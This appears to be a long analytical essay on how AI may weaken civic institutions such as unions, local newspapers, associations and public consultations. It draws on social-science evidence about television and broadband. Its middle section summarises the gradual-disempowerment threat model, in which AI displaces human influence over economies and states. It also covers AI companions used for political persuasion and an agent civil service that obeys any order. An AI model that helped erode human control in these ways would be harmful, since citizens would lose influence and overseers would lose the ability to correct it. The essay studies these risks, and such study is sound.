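# Can civil society institutions stay effective as artificial intelligence advances?

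## What civic institutions do and how machines can affect them

Civil society is the part of social life in which people act together for shared or public ends outside government, business and family. It includes trade unions, charities, churches, campaign groups, sports clubs and the volunteers who write Wikipedia. Civic institutions are the bodies and practices within it that last for decades and have settled roles and rules, such as a union's stewards and ballots or a newspaper's editors and corrections column. Artificial intelligence matters to them because much of their work is writing, reading, answering questions and coordinating people, and software can now do a good deal of all four.

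Scholars disagree about what counts as civil society. In the opening chapter of Paffenholz (2010), *Civil Society and Peacebuilding*, Christoph Spurk reviewed definitions from Locke to Habermas and settled on a sphere of voluntary action whose members make demands on government without trying to run it. This definition is enough to classify most institutions. Courts and ministries exercise state power and political parties compete for it, so all three fall outside civil society, even though democracy needs them.

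Newspapers and public consultations are harder to classify. Spurk excludes the mass media from civil society because professionals produce them for a living and ideally serve no particular interest. Rogers (2025), in *Time, Space and Information*, a study for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, instead treats the media and civil society as one core institution of democracy, because both hold governments to account between elections. Her grouping is more useful for studying AI, because a residents' association cannot object to a council's plans if it cannot find out what they are. Public consultations are run by a government agency, but taking part in them is a civic activity because the submissions come from people outside government. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, use a still broader definition of civic institutions that includes the rule of law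 and higher education, so a conclusion they reach about judges may not hold for a tenants' union.

These bodies can meet the definition and still do harm. Spurk's model includes groups that preach hatred, and Rogers acknowledges that civil society organisations can help to erode democracy. Anything that makes organising easier also helps harmful groups.

### Five functions

Spurk lists seven functions of civil society, from protecting citizens to delivering services. The five functions that matter most for the effects of AI include one he omits, bargaining with employers. He leaves it out because he is concerned mainly with dealings between citizens and the state.

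Civic institutions inform people, and their other functions depend on this. A woman who joined the *King City Rustler*, a small-town California paper, in 1977 told the Monterey County Weekly that it had a reporter at every city council and school board meeting that year. Nurses bargain when they negotiate pay through a union; a hospital can refuse a single nurse far more easily than a ward that may walk out. A parents' group checks power when it obtains the contract for a new school building and publishes the price. An angling club that writes to the river authority about a proposed discharge permit conveys opinion to officials, and probably some facts about the river as well.

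The last function is practice in acting together. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, described political associations in *Democracy In America* as "large free schools" where members learn how a large number of people keep order, advance towards one object and give way to one another. The treasurer of an allotment society learns the same things on a smaller scale. Machines affect this function differently from the rest. Software may well write better minutes than a nervous new secretary, but part of the value of taking minutes is that somebody learns how to do it, so members can learn less even as their association's paperwork improves.

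### What civic institutions run on

Civic institutions rely on their members' labour as stewards, moderators and envelope-stuffers. Members can also withhold their labour from someone else, such as an employer, which is where a union gets its strength. Institutions also need attention, both from the public and from the officials or editors who must read what the public sends. Tocqueville thought that scattered citizens could hardly combine without a newspaper, because people who shared an aim had no other way to find one another.

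Civic institutions' sources of money can vanish quickly. Advertising revenue at American newspapers fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $9.8 billion in 2022, according to Pew Research Center estimates cited by the Monterey County Weekly. The importance of legal rights is clearest where a government takes them away. Rogers describes how Ecuador, under President Rafael Correa, required every organisation to follow complex reporting rules or risk losing its legal status. The paperwork alone overwhelmed many small groups. She counts staff time as a separate resource because a group with full freedom of speech can say very little if its staff have no spare hours.

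Civic institutions also use costly signals, acts that show commitment because they take effort or sacrifice. When Tocqueville heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly sworn off spirits, he at first thought it was a joke, since they could have drunk water quietly at home. He later realized that making the vow in public gave them influence. A strike works in a similar way. Strikers lose wages every day, so a strike that lasts ten days shows the employer a level of commitment that a petition could not.

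Suppose a letter to a legislator takes an hour to write. People who care less about the issue than about an hour of their time will not write, so each letter is evidence that its sender cares at least that much. If writing a letter takes only ten seconds, it is evidence of much less concern, even though the text may be identical or better. The legislator can then no longer use letters to tell people who care a great deal from those who barely care or do not exist.

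### Surviving and working

Robustness is the ability of an institution to keep performing its function under stress, which requires more than survival. In a footnote to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson cites the sociologist Max Weber's observation that an organisation can continue after it has lost its meaning because some official makes a living from it.

The *Salinas Californian* is a modern example. It was once the main local news source in a city of 163,000 people. By late 2022 it had one journalist, and it did not cover the candidates for mayor or a police shortage so severe that the chief doubted his officers could respond to every theft. That journalist left in December. *The California newspaper that has no reporters left*, a *Los Angeles Times* article that ran in The Press Democrat, reported that the only original material from Salinas after that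 was paid obituaries. The paper kept publishing, so any count of surviving newspapers would include it. The Monterey County Weekly found that in January 2026 it was coming out three days a week with a single reporter, who also wrote listicles and state news for the owner's other titles.

Staff numbers alone can mislead too. Poynter (2026) reported that the owner of the *Merced Sun-Star*, also in California, laid off everyone except one reporter, whose salary came from a University of California, Berkeley programme. That reporter had joined to cover economic mobility and now had to cover almost everything.

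An institution can change and still be robust. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine had largely achieved that goal, it turned to birth defects and infant mortality. Hartzog and Silbey use this case to show how an organisation can change its purpose and remain stable. A newspaper that stopped printing but kept sending reporters to council meetings would also count as robust.

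### Four pressures and one help

AI can press on civic institutions in four ways, each of which bears on a different part of what they run on.

Replacement occurs when machines do the work of the people whose cooperation gave an institution its influence. If a port can unload ships without dockworkers, a dockworkers' strike no longer stops the port. The union may keep its hall, its lawyers and its legal right to strike, and find that the right is worth much less. (The wider hypothesis of gradual disempowerment extends this reasoning from unions to whole societies.)

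Flooding happens when machine-made submissions arrive faster than an institution can read or check them. Three officials who each spent ten minutes on a letter, seven hours a day, would get through 126 letters daily. At that rate, 2,000 letters would take them about sixteen working days, and 200,000 would take more than six years. The officials could use AI to read the letters too, which would largely solve the problem of volume, but they still wouldn't know how many people the letters represent.

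Interposition means that an AI service comes between an institution and its readers, members or donors. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what the council decided may get a correct answer drawn from a local paper's report and never visit the paper, which then gets neither a reader nor a subscription. The public is informed for now, but neither the chatbot's user nor the AI service has paid for the reporting.

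Surveillance is the use of machines to watch, identify and profile people who take part in civic life, for instance by matching faces at a march or sifting a group's messages. It discourages people from turning up, but how strongly is uncertain, because research that Rogers cites finds that repression can stifle civil society or mobilise people against the government.

AI can also strengthen small civic groups by lowering the cost of research, drafting, translation and coordination, which these groups lack the capacity to do enough of. For example, software that fills in forms could have helped an Ecuadorian workers' association comply with Correa's reporting rules.

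### Why the cost of organising matters

Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless something forces them to or rewards them separately for it. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on a crop. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff is adopted, so he and the other farmers do not pay.

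When a campaign costs less, fewer people need to share the bill. Suppose a late bus would be worth $40 a year to each of 5,000 households, or $200,000 in all, and a campaign to win it would take $10,000 worth of somebody's time. The benefit is twenty times the cost, yet no household would run the campaign alone, and at least 250 would have to split the bill to break even in the first year. Finding those households and agreeing who pays what is itself expensive. Olson counts communication, bargaining and staffing among the costs of organisation, and their total rises with the size of the group. If software cuts the cost of the campaign to $1,000, 25 households are enough. At $30, a single household gains by running the campaign alone. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged", and it needs no organisation.

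That is the best theoretical reason to expect AI to help civil society, and it should help most where people are numerous, scattered and poor. Olson observed that the unemployed are not organised anywhere and that most consumers are not either, while small groups of large firms organise well enough.

AI may weaken civic groups in two ways. A campaign that one resident runs with software shows officials only one resident's interest, and they may discount it if they know how little effort it took. AI may also weaken what Olson called selective incentives, the benefits that lasting organisations reserve for members. American farm organisations collect much of their dues through rebates from linked cooperatives and insurers, and associations of doctors and lawyers offer publications, referrals and insurance. Where the benefit is mainly information or advice, a chatbot may supply something close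 to it for free, which removes one reason to join. How much this matters is an empirical question, but AI could plausibly make groups harder to sustain even as it makes them easier to start.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, noted that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated that baldly, the argument is too strong, because people do give time and money to large causes. Olson himself thought his theory was not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic bodies, and it explains unions and trade lobbies better than food banks.

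### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write, summarise and converse, have been able to draft a passable letter for years. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by using software on someone's behalf, are newer. By late 2026 an ordinary user can have an agent browse the web, send email and fill in online forms through accounts the user connects. One person can ask an agent to find out which public body is taking comments on a plan, draft a comment and file it, all without opening that body's website. The secretary of a small association can hand over the mailing list and the grant application in the same way. Agents still make mistakes, especially on long or difficult work, but a comment to a planning board is a fairly undemanding task.

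To judge how an institution fares against such tools, we need to ask what it depended on, what the technology changed, and what then survived or failed. The *Salinas Californian* depended on advertising, and local papers lost much of theirs to online services. The paper kept its title and a thin print run but lost most of its coverage of Salinas. This decline was well under way before chatbots could answer readers' questions, so identifying what AI changed takes particular care when an institution was already losing money or members.

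## Arguments that civic institutions will fail, and the replies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most general reason to expect AI to harm civic institutions more than earlier technologies did. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people have kept their influence over society largely because society could not run without them, and that AI may end that need. The paper is about economies, cultures and states. It mentions unions in a single clause and public consultations in half a sentence, so readers have to infer most of what it implies for civil society.

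### The gradual disempowerment argument

The argument makes six claims, beginning with the present. People take part in large systems, such as markets and governments, that mostly give them things they want. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies people's wants, individually or collectively. They do not think alignment happens by itself. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and killed their own citizens.

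People keep these systems aligned in two ways. One is explicit control, through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or giving to a cause. The other is implicit influence, which comes from being needed. A government that wants engineers has to run schools, and one that depends on income tax has a reason to keep people in work. The paper draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for resources and soldiers. It argues that implicit influence probably matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

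Civic institutions rely on both deliberate action and the need for people's labor. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. A vote or petition does not depend as directly on a person's job.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence will shrink if economies and states come to rely less on human work and thought. Labour receives around 60% of American GDP, a share they describe as stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People who lose their wages also lose money they could donate, pay in union dues or withhold in a boycott. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, workers moved to more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work, which would leave few other tasks to move to. Most of the forecast depends on this premise, though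 a single trade could still lose its bargaining power even if the premise is false.

AI would also follow society's existing bad incentives more efficiently. A company that profits from addictive content could try out far more versions of it. Problems in one system would then spread to the others, because firms that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit lobbying for permission to replace more. If a government responded by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on it for their living, but it would no longer need their taxes. A policy meant to make up for their lost economic power would therefore reduce their political power.

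The last claim is that if these systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to control resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to meet basic needs. The paper counts that as an existential catastrophe. It also describes a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say. It compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and links between tribes have in some ways flourished while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Similarly, a residents' association could gain members and publish better newsletters while losing every dispute with the council.

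### Unions and protest

Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers can replace workers with AI. They also expect harmful industries to easily use AI to fill jobs that some people would have refused.

On protest, they argue that police and soldiers restrain a government because it cannot treat their communities too badly and because individual officers can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons remove much of both restraints. A government with enough of them might predict unrest and stop it before it exerted any pressure. They add that public consultations may also count for less as the state needs less cooperation.

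These passages are speculative and offer little evidence from actual strikes or protests. People can have influence without being needed. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet governments in rich democracies that try to cut pensions usually meet fierce resistance, because pensioners have votes, organisation and spare time. Being needed gives workers power only when they can withhold their labour together. Enslaved people in the American South had almost no say in the plantation economy, even though they were indispensable to it.

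A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners are a minority with allies among workers, because their children work and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. A whole population living on state payments would have no such allies. That seems right to me only for a society far more automated than the one in which unions bargain today.

Another reply is that trustworthy AI would look after its users and warn them when they were losing power. Kulveit and colleagues think making individual systems trustworthy is not enough, because a company's AI could serve the company faithfully while competition pushed every company to cut people out. Owning shares in AI firms would not necessarily protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still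 lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Does the comparison with oil states hold?

The closest thing to real-world evidence for this argument is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to tax its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and that untaxed citizens take less part in politics. They reason that other states might develop in the same way if AI profits funded their governments.

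Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after allowing for other differences between them. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: low taxes and patronage dampened demands for representation, oil money paid for security forces, and oil-based growth did not bring the social changes, such as more education and specialised work, that help people organise.

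Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries with one another can mislead. A country with a weak government and few factories will look dependent on oil because it has little else to sell, and it may be a dictatorship for the same underlying reasons. They followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such link, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

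Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and took the profit. When Andersen and Ross allowed for that change, they found that oil did hinder democracy in the later period. If they are right, it matters a great deal for democracy whether the government controls the money.

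Oil is an imperfect comparison for AI because private companies collect most AI profits today, and governments have to tax them like other businesses. A government that lived on those taxes might come to depend on the companies more than on its citizens, which would be a different problem from an oil-funded dictatorship. The clearest finding in the research is also that oil helps dictatorships last longer. Norway was a settled democracy with strong unions when it struck oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. The oil record therefore gives some support to the fear that AI will harm countries where civic institutions are already weak, but much less to the forecast that established institutions will decay. The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, because an oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff the police, and AI might replace some of them.

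### What Kulveit and colleagues would do

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. Researchers would measure human influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. Governments would limit AI's role by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. People would gain new means of influence, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for their interests. The last remedy is basic research on how a whole society of people and machines could stay responsive to people.

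According to the paper, limits on AI will probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more money it costs them. The paper also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. One item on its list is to make institutions "more robust to human obsolescence", but it does not explain how a union or a newspaper would do this.

### Damage from inside institutions

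The gradual disempowerment argument depends on machines that outperform people at most work, but Hartzog and Silbey argue that even the AI of 2025, used as its designers intended, damages institutions from within. They say this happens because its design invites people to hand over tasks, defer to its decisions and deal with it instead of one another. They call these invitations "affordances".

Handing tasks to AI erodes expertise. An employee who takes over a job learns how it works and adapts it to new conditions, but if software takes over, nobody learns the job. Hartzog and Silbey think the institution loses either way, because people lose skill when the software is right and somebody has to find and repair the damage when it is wrong. They cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and others, in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort when using generative AI. They also cite press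 reports that a system at the US Food and Drug Administration invented studies. These findings are relevant, but they cover only individual workers and one agency, and a survey of people's own impressions cannot show that an institution lost expertise over several years.

Deferring to software hides the rules an institution uses to make decisions. A patient whose insurer uses AI to reject a bill may learn only that the treatment costs more, and cannot contest the reason without being told it. The paper's best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. Hartzog and Silbey also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and disobeyed orders to report it. They argue that a machine cannot show that kind of courage because it has nothing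 to lose.

The paper's evidence on isolation comes mainly from offices and schools. In one study, 54% of workers who received "workslop", AI output that makes more work for the recipient, thought the sender less creative, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy. In another, half of students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. The most important point for associations is that AI can help people write complaints, but settling them takes people who trust one another enough to form a coalition. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with older work on the decline of American associations, which cannot show what AI adds to that decline.

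Several other steps in the argument depend on how Hartzog and Silbey think current AI systems work. They write that AI can only look backwards, rarely has original ideas and will inevitably make factual errors. The claim about originality has become less plausible, because AI systems solved long-standing mathematical problems in 2026. The claim that AI cannot show courage may hold up longer, because a more capable system still has no job to lose. Other harms depend on choices that designers could change, such as whether an insurer's software gives reasons for its decisions. In the revised abstract, Hartzog and Silbey still call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". That goes well beyond the evidence, because particular failures show that AI can damage an institution, not that every use will.

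Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, asked what Hartzog and Silbey were comparing AI with. In a response drafted with the help of the AI model Claude, he objects that they describe institutions as they should work, and that someone who cannot afford a lawyer is often choosing between imperfect AI help and no help. The law professor Paul Horwitz, who discusses the response in a Jotwell review (2026), finds this somewhat beside the point, because the paper is about how institutions hold together and Perlman is weighing AI's harms against its benefits. Horwitz instead questions whether AI is the cause, since he thinks commitment to institutional roles was already collapsing and AI may be speeding that up. As an example of the earlier collapse, he cites the *New York Times* reporters who revolted in 2020 against the editor of a separate section.

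Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who commented on the paper, praised it in *How Generative AI is destroying society* but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because the critique fits current approaches and not every possible kind of AI. However, some of the best evidence, including the Dutch case, does not concern generative AI, so the narrower title would not cover it. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the gap between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, which are local action, electoral reform and bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance. They also discussed the case for tools built for a particular institution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is a death sentence for civic institutions.

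Perlman's question is a good one to ask about small civic groups. AI's effect on an institution's expertise depends largely on whether it fills a gap or takes a job in which somebody would have learned. A tenants' association that has never had a translator loses no expertise when software translates its leaflets, but a newspaper that stops hiring junior reporters loses the people who would have become its senior ones.

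### Old weaknesses and new agents

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, begin with the troubles democracies already have. By their figures, 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion of 7.5 billion in 2016. They then ask what would happen if AI agents could do a wide range of computer tasks as well as a competent person but still needed people to direct them.

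They identify four existing strains that such agents could worsen. One is economic insecurity, which makes voters more willing to take a chance on leaders who attack democratic rules. Agents could add to this insecurity by displacing office workers, much as the loss of manufacturing damaged many American towns. Another is the poor state of public debate. People may abandon online forums if they cannot tell whether they are arguing with a person or a machine that can produce endless arguments and sources.

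Corporate power also strains civic institutions. American employers pay over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If those five companies captured a sixth of the wage bill, their revenue would roughly double. They might also own the agents through which people do everything else online, which would make them intermediaries on a much larger scale than a chatbot that summarises the news. The remaining strain comes from elected leaders who use the law to capture courts, media and universities. Agents could help them by searching surveillance data and acting on what they found.

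Lazar and Cuéllar add some newer threats, including automated cyberattacks and a civil service of AI agents that never refuses an order. The most original threat involves AI companions. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that targeted advertising changes few minds because it is one-way communication, whereas friends can be very persuasive. A companion could befriend thousands of people cheaply, and whoever bought the company behind it could later use those friendships for political purposes. The authors say nobody yet knows how well this would work.

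Lazar and Cuéllar have good reason to be wary of forecasts that civic institutions will fail. Many people predicted that AI-generated content would bring down democracies, but by September 2025 the two judged it "more or less irrelevant so far" compared with other threats. This is useful evidence against alarm about fake videos and elections, but weaker evidence about individual institutions, because generated comments could swamp a small public agency without affecting any election. Lazar and Cuéllar also think AI agents could help citizens organise and deliberate, but insist that people must keep setting the agenda, forming a common will and making the final choice.

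### Will institutions have time to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the main argument for expecting slower change. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people and organisations adopt it, and adoption takes a long time. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

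They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell uses law to illustrate the difference: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. Electricity shows why the last stage is slow. Factory owners gained little by putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, since a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

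If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly even when AI improves quickly, a union has time to negotiate new terms and a newsroom has time to write rules and discover which tools fail. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they declined to treat the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as support for their thesis, and found it strange that a single product update should change anyone's view of where AI was heading. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute the thesis. Better models are progress in invention, and a critic would have to show that organisations are also changing quickly. Critics continue to dispute the thesis, and the 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

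Slow adoption protects some institutions better than others. A hospital can delay using AI until it has tested the technology, but a public agency cannot delay receiving AI-written comments, because anyone with an account on an AI service can send them. The agency may take years to approve a tool for sorting them, and the longer it takes to adapt, the longer it will struggle with the volume of comments.

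A "normal" technology can still do harm. The internet is a normal technology by this definition, and many American newspapers failed to replace the advertising they lost to it, even though they had years to do so.

### What the cases can check

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an institution should lose influence as others need its members less, and legal rights should only delay the loss. Ports, print shops and mines offer a test, because machines replaced much of their labour decades ago. If dockworkers kept high pay and a say in their work long after the machines arrived, that would suggest that contracts and organisation matter more than Kulveit and colleagues claim. A union doing well in 2026 is weaker evidence against them, since the worst outcomes they describe require AI that can do nearly everything.

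Hartzog and Silbey imply that institutions that use AI in their own work will lose skill and trust, even if they use it carefully. Newsrooms and volunteer communities have adopted different rules, so researchers can compare them. A newsroom that used AI for years, continued to train reporters and kept its readers' trust would be a serious counterexample.

If Lazar and Cuéllar are right, AI should do the most damage to institutions that were already weak. The same chatbot should hurt a newspaper with one reporter more than a newspaper with a full newsroom and loyal subscribers. If it hurt both equally, AI itself would deserve more of the blame.

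Narayanan and Kapoor's work suggests that a capable tool will take years to have its full effects, and that institutions will adapt in that time. To check this, we need to know when the tool began to cause trouble for each institution and when that institution had a response that worked.

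## What television and broadband did to associations

Barely 10% of American homes had a television in 1950, and 90% did by 1959. In *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995), the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for much of the later decline in American associations. It gave people something to do at home on evenings when their parents might have gone to a meeting. It had not taken over anyone's job or overwhelmed any institution with messages.

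Membership of parent-teacher associations, fraternal lodges, trade unions and bowling leagues had fallen by roughly 25% to 50% over two or three decades. Putnam rejected most of the obvious explanations. Long working hours were an unlikely cause, because people who worked longer belonged to more groups. Money worries did not explain the decline either, since the affluent had withdrawn slightly more than the poor. Americans had also become much better educated, which should have raised membership. The big difference he found was between generations. Allowing for education, people born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 associations each, and people born in the late 1960s to about 1.1.

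Putnam noticed that the most active generation was also the last to grow up without television. The timing fits only loosely, because the decline began with people born in the early 1930s, who were already in their early twenties when sets became common. He also drew on surveys, in which people who read newspapers more than average and watched television less belonged to 76% more civic organisations than people who did the reverse. From such comparisons, he estimated that the growth in viewing might directly account for a quarter to a half of the decline. In his book *Bowling Alone* (2000), he attributed about 25% of the decline to television and perhaps half to generational change, with some overlap between the two.

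Putnam admitted that most such surveys compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show whether television viewing or civic withdrawal came first. People who dislike meetings may watch television for that reason. The sociologist Paul Starr (2000), in *The Public Vanishes*, accepted that civic activity had fallen but found no evidence in Putnam's data that television had made the younger generations less civic. He thought it just as plausible that people who came of age after the Depression and the Second World War had found public life less urgent and more tainted. In *The American Prospect* (2005), Putnam wrote that many readers had wrongly taken him to blame television alone. He also named three causes he had overlooked: growing inequality, growing diversity and the decay of organisations that mobilise people.

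### Skocpol's rival explanation

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist and sociologist at Harvard, centres her account on the decay of mobilising organisations. In an essay for *The American Prospect*, she argued that the people who ran American civic life had stopped needing members. An organiser who wanted national influence in 1950 had to build a federation of local groups that met regularly, paid dues and elected delegates. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs in 1955, while the National Organization for Women had about 280,000 members and 800 chapters at its peak in 1993.

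Between the two dates, the civil rights and women's movements discredited associations that kept out Black people or admitted only one sex, and the Vietnam war made patriotic lodges less attractive to young men. Educated women, who had run many local groups, took paid jobs. Power moved to Washington, where a staff of lawyers and lobbyists could achieve more than a thousand local branches could. Foundation grants and bought mailing lists then let people start an organisation without recruiting anyone in person. Skocpol quotes two researchers who said managers liked members who joined by post because "they contribute without 'meddling'". The number of national associations in one standard directory rose from about 6,500 in 1958 to almost 23,000 in 1990, while the old federations shrank.

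She thinks ordinary people lost influence as a result of the change. In 1944 the American Legion, a veterans' federation, drafted the GI Bill, which paid for returning soldiers to go to college, and thousands of its local posts campaigned for it. University presidents and liberal officials had at first preferred much less generous benefits. When President Clinton proposed national health insurance in 1993, the advocacy groups on his side had no comparable network, and the plan failed. The comparison gives her view some support, though health insurance had richer opponents than veterans' benefits did.

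In *Disconnection and Reorganization*, Skocpol, Cobb and Klofstad (2005) compare the two explanations using the affiliations that Massachusetts state senators listed in an official directory, recorded at five-year intervals from 1900 to 2000. Before 1970, at least 70% of the senators who listed any groups named two or more popular associations or ones that recruited across social classes. By the 1990s, fewer than half did. The share with two or more ties to bodies without members, such as charity boards and funds, rose from 5% or less before 1960 to 40% or more after 1980.

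Massachusetts state senators left the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Elks faster than other men in the state did. Skocpol had predicted this, while Putnam's theory implies that senators and ordinary citizens should have left the old associations at about the same rate. Putnam was partly right, because membership groups made up a smaller share of what younger senators listed, whatever year they took office. The evidence covers only forty politicians at a time in one state, and they may have listed whatever looked respectable.

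Skocpol's account may be more relevant to AI than Putnam's. Mailing lists made organising cheaper, and they led to more organisations with less for members to do. Software that writes appeals, researches policy and answers supporters' questions could also let a group manage with fewer staff and volunteers. That will depend on the group's leaders, who could instead use the time they save to visit branches.

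### How mountains can isolate the effect of television

Better evidence on Putnam's claim comes from rural Indonesia. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, the economist Benjamin Olken (2009) used data from about 600 villages in East and Central Java. He could not simply compare villages that watched a lot of television with villages that watched little, because cause and effect might be reversed. If a lazy village head let the clubs die, people might watch more television because there was nothing else to do.

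Olken therefore needed something that changed how much television people watched but had no other connection with their clubs. He used Java's mountains. Stations broadcast mainly from a few large cities, and mountains block the signal to some villages, so two villages in the same district and about equally far from the city can receive different numbers of channels. Olken compared villages only with others in their own district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from towns.

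Next he checked whether the villages with good reception were different to begin with. He looked at 24 characteristics, including the number of mosques, schools and sports groups. Many of these characteristics were recorded in 1990, before private television arrived. Reception was related to three of the 24, but none of these relationships was statistically significant once he dropped two extreme subdistricts out of 155. He also had to show that people with better reception watched and listened more. Each extra channel was associated with about 14 more minutes a day of television and radio, an increase of 8%. Roughly half of that increase was radio, because the same mountains block both signals, so the study cannot separate the two.

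He then compared the villages' local groups. The average village had 179, or one for every 15 adults. Each extra channel went with about 7% fewer groups, or about 12 in an average village, and with 11% lower attendance at group meetings. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and savings clubs declined the most, while religious, health and women's groups showed no clear decline. People did not make up for it by visiting their friends more. The share who said that most people can be trusted fell by about four percentage points, from an average of 25%, which suggests that television did more than take up people's time.

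Villages behind mountains may still differ from others in some way nobody measured. Olken addressed this with national data from before and after private channels began broadcasting in 1993. Participation fell more in places that gained more channels, with each additional channel reducing the chance that a person had taken part in any social organisation in the previous three months by 2.4 percentage points. Because two different methods found that television reduced participation, this is the strongest evidence that broadcasting can weaken associations.

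### Turnout in the United States

In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), the economist Matthew Gentzkow studied how the arrival of television affected voting in the United States. Some cities had a station in 1941, while others waited more than ten years, partly because the government banned new stations during the Second World War and froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. Signals from large cities also reached small rural counties nearby, so he could compare similar counties that got television at different times. He had election returns from 3,081 counties.

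Television reduced turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2% per decade after it arrived, enough to explain half of the fall since the 1950s. The estimate for presidential years would explain about a quarter of the decline, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gentzkow's explanation for the difference is that people gave up newspapers and radio, which covered local races, for television, which mostly did not. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates for Congress. (Online classified advertising later hurt local newspapers in a different way, by taking their income.)

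Although voting takes far less time than running a parents' association, and these results therefore do not measure the decline Putnam described, they show that a new medium can harm civic life by displacing a more useful one. Radio seems to have had the opposite effect. Gentzkow cites research by David Strömberg that found radio raised turnout in elections for governor during the New Deal, perhaps because people could listen while reading the paper.

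### Broadband in Britain and Italy

Broadband signals fade along copper telephone wire, so British households nearer their exchange could get faster internet. Engineers had laid out the telephone network in the 1930s, when the length of wire between a house and its exchange made no difference to a call. In *Broadband Internet and social capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) combined a map of the exchanges with surveys that followed households from 1997 to 2017. They tested whether people who lived nearer an exchange changed their habits more than people who lived farther away.

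Once broadband became common after 2005, living 1.8 kilometres closer to the telephone exchange, where connections were faster, made people 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations. The fall was 7.8% for the kind of group Putnam cared about most, such as volunteering associations, and 5.1% for groups such as political parties. Before broadband, distance from the exchange had made no difference to trends in participation, so the layout of the old network probably had not already separated people who join groups from people who don't. The percentages are relative to modest starting rates, but Geraci and colleagues estimate that the change affected about 450,000 people.

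They found no significant effect on friendships. People apparently kept seeing their friends but stopped serving on committees, where they would have met people they knew less well. A survey that covered only loneliness or close friends could miss this loss.

The British result does not hold everywhere. Stefan Bauernschuster and colleagues (2014) studied parts of East Germany where the telephone company had installed fibre-optic cable that was incompatible with early broadband. They found no significant effect of the internet on social ties or civic participation. Geraci and colleagues point out that Germans were already more active in civic life. Germans also used the internet more for community affairs, while the British used it more for shopping and entertainment. These differences are consistent with Lazar and Cuéllar's view that new technology harms weak institutions most, but a comparison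 of two countries cannot establish it.

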